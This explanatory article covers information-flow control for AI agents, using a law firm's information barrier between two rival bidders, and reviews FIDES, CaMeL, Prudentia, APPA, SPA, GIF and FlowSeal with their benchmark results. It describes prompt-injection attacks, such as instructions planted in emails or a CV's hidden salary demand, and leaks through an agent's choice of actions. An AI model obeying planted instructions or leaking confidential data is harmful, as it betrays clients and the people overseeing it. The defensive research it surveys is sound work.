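The firm can take its reader lists from its ACLs. The senior partner and Omar can read Beta's memo, and the partner and Ines can read Alpha's valuation. If the partner asks an assistant to compare the two bids, only the partner can read the result, because no one else is on both lists. If the partner then asks for a note to Ines in the same conversation, the software blocks it because Ines isn't on the memo's list. It does this even if the note doesn't quote the memo and just recommends opening at $42.10.

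Brewer and Nash's model does not allow for a partner who works on both sides. IFC lets the partner read everything and restricts where the results may go. Bhatt and colleagues' rule on recipients compares the same sets of people as IFC does, but before the model reads anything, so the software needs the list of recipients in advance. With IFC, the partner can compare the bids first and decide later to send the result to Ines, although the assistant may by then have written a note that it can't send.

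A second label records whether an outsider could have written the data. The bankers' email is untrusted, and so is anything the agent writes after reading it. Costa and colleagues suggest two rules:

- **Trust.** The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- **Readers.** The agent may send data only if every recipient may read it.

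The second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. The bankers' email might cause the agent to write a reply containing Beta's limit, but the reply wouldn't leave the firm because the bankers aren't on the memo's reader list.

To enforce an information barrier, a firm has to apply the reader rule every time. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data if doing so satisfies either rule, reasoning that if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, the user probably meant to send the data. That is sensible when the only threat is an outsider. But it would defeat an information barrier, because the partner's comparison of the two bids may contain nothing untrusted, and the note to Ines would then pass.

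### How FIDES keeps an agent useful

Once the partner's assistant has read both clients' files, it can't write to Omar about Beta or to Ines about Alpha for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to avoid this. It withholds data from the main model, which they call the planner, when that data would make the planner's label more restrictive:

1. A tool, such as a document search, returns a result with a label.
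2. If adding the result wouldn't tighten the label on the planner's context, the planner receives it in full.
3. Otherwise the software stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. It can do this for individual fields, so the planner might receive an email's date but not its text.
4. The planner can use the name in a later action, such as "send memo_1 to Omar". The software fills in the contents and checks their label against the recipient.
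5. If the task requires someone to read the contents, the planner can pass them to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which keeps the restrictions.
6. If the planner can't choose its next step without knowing what a variable contains, it can open the variable and accept the tighter label.

Suppose the partner wants a summary of Beta's memo sent to Omar, and then Alpha's timetable sent to Ines. The isolated model writes the summary, and the planner forwards it without reading it. The planner's label hasn't changed, so it can still write to Ines. An agent that had read the memo couldn't send the second email.

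The planner can also limit the isolated model to a yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a firm could let the planner act on a yes or no taken from an untrusted email, because an answer that short can't contain a hostile instruction. Keeping answers short gives much less protection against leaking secrets. The answer to "Is Beta's limit above $42?" might be all that Alpha needs, so even a yes or no taken from the memo should keep the memo's reader list.

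Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can guarantee "explicit secrecy", which means that restricted data doesn't flow directly into something an unauthorised person can observe. But an agent's choice of actions can still reveal a secret. Suppose the planner learns whether Beta's limit is above $42 and, only if it is, sends Ines a timetable she is allowed to read. The timetable contains nothing about Beta, but if Ines knows the condition, she can infer from its arrival that the limit is above $42. Preventing this would require something close to noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

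A firm would also need to change two of FIDES's defaults. The software normally treats the user's request as public, so if the partner typed "Beta will go to $42", the figure would have no restriction. It also checks the agent's actions but not the answers shown to the user. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but an agent with shared notes could show Ines a note that Omar's session had saved. The design allows a firm to label requests and check answers.

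### What the AgentDojo results show

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark also includes 36 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in material the agent reads. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, while the variables mainly helped the agent finish its work.

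These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks halved the basic agent's average success rate across the four environments, from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%. It did badly on travel because the checks rarely blocked those tasks in the first place and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Current models presumably handle variables better still.

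A better model can't recover every lost task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent.

The labels in this test were unrealistically good. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so the researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm wouldn't know in advance where attackers will hide their instructions. The test also used variables only for untrusted data, not confidential data, so the example of the partner's two emails follows from the design but is untested.

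AgentDojo is now weaker evidence for label checks. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *APPA* because current frontier models resist its attacks without any defence. If every attack already fails, the benchmark can't show that the checks make an agent safer, although it can still measure how much legitimate work they block. The case for checks now depends more on the argument that they will still work when somebody finds an attack the models don't resist.

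CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is similar to FIDES. One model turns the user's request into a program before it reads anything untrusted, and an isolated model handles the untrusted text. Every value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can read a variable's contents and revise its plan. CaMeL therefore suits a request like "send Omar a summary of the memo" better than one like "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

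CaMeL also gives each tool its own policy. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that such policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't. But the guarantee then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

### Label creep

Reader lists can only shrink as an agent reads more. Once Omar's agent has read Beta's memo, for instance, it can no longer send Ines even a harmless note about Gamma. An agent with a long enough memory could end up unable to write to anybody. The designers of ADEPT-50 faced this problem, known as label creep, in the 1960s.

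In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. Their simulation, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used no language models. Each task was a network of tool calls, typically 20, in which some calls needed the results of others. Some calls introduced a "high" label, which spread to every agent that received the result or passed it on, and no agent could lose the label. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

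They compared several ways of connecting the agents:

- In a mesh, every agent could contact every other.
- In a star, all messages went through a central coordinator.
- In a ring, each agent could contact only its two neighbours.
- In a hierarchy, managers and a supervisor passed messages between the agents.
- Five random networks had different numbers of links.
- An ideal network for each task had only the direct links that the task needed.

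With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of affected calls exceeded the ideal by about five percentage points in the star, four in the hierarchy and three in the ring. The mesh matched the ideal because its messages go straight to their destination and don't label other agents on the way. Better-connected systems lost less, with a rank correlation between link density and loss as strong as −0.96. That figure comes from only nine networks, so the direction is clearer than the exact strength.

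Adding agents also reduced the loss, but it gave the firm more links to watch. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, while a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement. But even the ideal networks lost a substantial share of calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss, which means somebody must eventually be able to loosen a label.

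The measure probably overstates the harm. It counts every call made under a high label, though a real system would block only some of those calls. It also counts the sensitive calls themselves, so if 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the figure can't fall below 50%. The conclusion also follows partly from the simulation's assumption that labels can never be removed.

A law firm can't copy the mesh unchanged, because the barrier exists to prevent links between Alpha's agent and Beta's. The advice on dedicated agents fits much better. If Beta's agent reads only Beta's files, and the same team may open all of them, its reader list never shrinks. Label creep would then mostly affect the partner, the coordinating agent, and anyone who must write to people outside the firm.

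### Ways to lose less work

Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests are usually unfair to information flow control because they compare an agent that uses it and must finish without human help with an undefended agent that may do anything. Many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions, and an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules in advance. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to vouch for an untrusted email once, instead of approving each action the email calls for.

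With a small reasoning model, o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia and FIDES had similar completion rates, but Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed and FIDES needed 36.8. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every action in a successfully completed task, so the approval counts measure how often the agent would interrupt someone but don't test how well that person would decide.

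APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, works out the label an action would produce before the action runs. This matters when a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because a check on the agent's current label would allow the action. When APPA blocks an action, it lists the permitted ways forward. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one action, or run the data through an approved program that removes the sensitive parts. The agent can also do the reading in a temporary copy of itself, which starts with the same label, returns an answer in a fixed form, and then disappears. The fixed form does not by itself free the answer from its reader list.

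Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no action can break the release rules without an approval for that exact action, and that discarding a temporary copy leaves the original agent's label unchanged. They tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long corporate scenarios that exercise the features it adds, and 64% to 77% on the other benchmark. For one of the models, removing the suggested ways forward cut the Bench-Corp figure to 35%, and there were still no successful attacks. The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

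SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, has the planner write one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software checks the labels throughout the plan before any of it runs, and rejects the whole plan if an action breaks a rule. It also gives each step the labels of any data that determined whether the step would run. SPA would therefore treat the timetable for Ines as confidential to Beta, which FIDES doesn't guarantee, because Beta's limit determined whether the agent sent it.

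In tests with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without the label checks and only 29% with them. The checks stopped only four more attacks out of 949, because planning first had already stopped nearly all of them. Most of the rejected plans broke the trust rule, so these results are little guide to how much reader lists alone would reduce task completion.

SPA also keeps labels on saved results. A later planner receives a description of each result but not its contents, and the original label applies again when a plan uses the result. Omar's note about the board's limit would have the same reader list on Thursday as on Monday. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved the right kind of saved result in about 90% of the cases where one existed. These tests covered one user's agent. If both teams shared a memory, even a description such as "Beta's maximum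 price" would reveal too much to Ines's agent.

**Estimating influence.** The other designs treat a model's output as if it drew on everything in the context. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each passage affected the output. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scored 82 bits of influence on the AI agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria.

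This approach could in principle detect that Beta's memo influenced a recommended bid of $42.10. A computer-checked proof establishes that the score doesn't understate the flow of information, but the proof covers only vanishingly small changes to a passage, which excludes replacing $42 with $39 in the memo. GIF was also less accurate at detecting privacy leaks, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 on two tests of prompt injection. Those scores came from tests in which the sensitive words were already identified. In the working version, GIF highlights the most influential passages and another language model decides whether to allow the action.

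**Letting a separate model release information.** FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, labels each record by its source and intercepts every attempt to write or share. A separate model must approve any output that might contain protected information. It doesn't receive the conversation, so the person asking can't argue with it. Across eight kinds of extraction attempt, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% for the best of five other defences.

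Protected information provably can't flow to a less protected place unless the model that controls releases lets it through. This is a real improvement on asking the agent to be discreet, and the results held for three different agent models. But the guarantee depends on the releasing model's judgement, and even a 1% leak rate would be uncomfortable between two rival bidders.

### What if the labels are wrong?

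All of these designs depend on correct labels. If someone saves Beta's memo in Alpha's folder, the software may give it Alpha's reader list. The software would then let the agent send the memo to Ines but not to Omar. The proofs would still hold, because they cover only what happens after a document is labeled.

Also, if a document's ACL gives too many people access, a label taken from it will too. Other sources of labels have problems as well. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledged that someone may have shared it more widely. Štorek and colleagues assigned labels with simple rules and left better labelling to later work.

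APPA is the most practical approach for a firm with years of unlabelled files. It marks each file's label as unknown and lets the agent work with the file, but before a sensitive action it requires an approved program to determine the label. If no program can, APPA blocks the action. This prevents an unlabelled memo from being treated as public by default, but it doesn't protect against a memo with the wrong label.

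The designs also rely on other things that a firm would have to check:

| Design | What else has to be right |
|---|---|
| FIDES | The rules for each tool, and the user's own request |
| Prudentia | The person who vouches for data or approves actions |
| APPA | The description of what each tool reads and sends, and the people or programs that grant approvals |
| SPA | The rules for each tool, and the user's own request |
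| GIF | The model that makes the final decision |
| FlowSeal | The model that compares outputs with protected records, and some other defence against prompt injection |

### Who may loosen a label?

Somebody has to authorise the release of Beta's price in the formal offer to the target's board. Computer scientists call this declassification.

Banks have a comparable procedure for people. When a deal team needs help from an analyst on the other side of the barrier, a compliance officer decides whether to bring the analyst "over the wall". The officer records who crossed, when and why, and the bank restricts the analyst's other work until the information is public or out of date. In IFC terms, approval adds the analyst to the deal's reader list, so the analyst can receive anything with the deal's label, possibly for months.

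Declassification can be much narrower. An APPA approval covers one exact message to named recipients and works once. It doesn't change the label on the memo or on the agent's context, so a second message needs a second approval. The firm sets the limits of each approver's authority in advance. A compliance officer might be allowed to release Beta's price to the target's board but never to the Alpha team, and nothing the model writes can extend that authority. Such approvals would leave a court with a better record than most wall-crossings do.

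Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify a whole piece of data, just as they can vouch for an untrusted email. They preferred to have users approve individual actions, because whether to release something depends so much on the situation. Omar's case supports that choice, since he should be able to send the price to Beta's finance director without making it available for every email his agent writes later.

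Deciding who gives the approval is harder. Prudentia asks the user, which makes sense when the system is protecting the user, but an information barrier may have to restrain the user. A partner in a hurry could approve the note to Ines with one click, so the approval should come from someone with no stake in sending it. Even the compliance officer can't properly release Beta's price to Alpha without Beta's consent, because Beta is entitled to its confidentiality. APPA can require several approvals for one action, so a firm could make the client's consent one of them.

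APPA also allows the approver to be a language model, and FlowSeal normally uses one. A model might be good enough to approve the release of a meeting date. But no bank would let a model bring an analyst over the wall on its own authority, and a release across the barrier deserves the same caution. IFC at least helps a human approver more than proofreading does, because a draft that recommends $42.10 looks harmless, but its label shows that Beta's memo was in the context.

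### Use in commercial products

Very little of this has clearly reached the products that banks and law firms buy. Copilot copies sensitivity labels to new documents, which is a simple form of label tracking, but it doesn't compare reader lists before every action. FIDES has come closest to a commercial release in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Kravchenko and colleagues report that the framework's documentation covers FIDES's mechanisms, including automatic hiding of data and an isolated model. No bank or law firm appears to have published an account of using these mechanisms to enforce an information barrier.

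A firm that built on the toolkit would have to supply the labels and rules itself. Kravchenko and colleagues did this in two ways to compare FIDES with APPA. On Bench-Corp, attacks against FIDES succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs because the researchers' rules didn't cover details such as the exact recipient of a message or which approvals had to come first.
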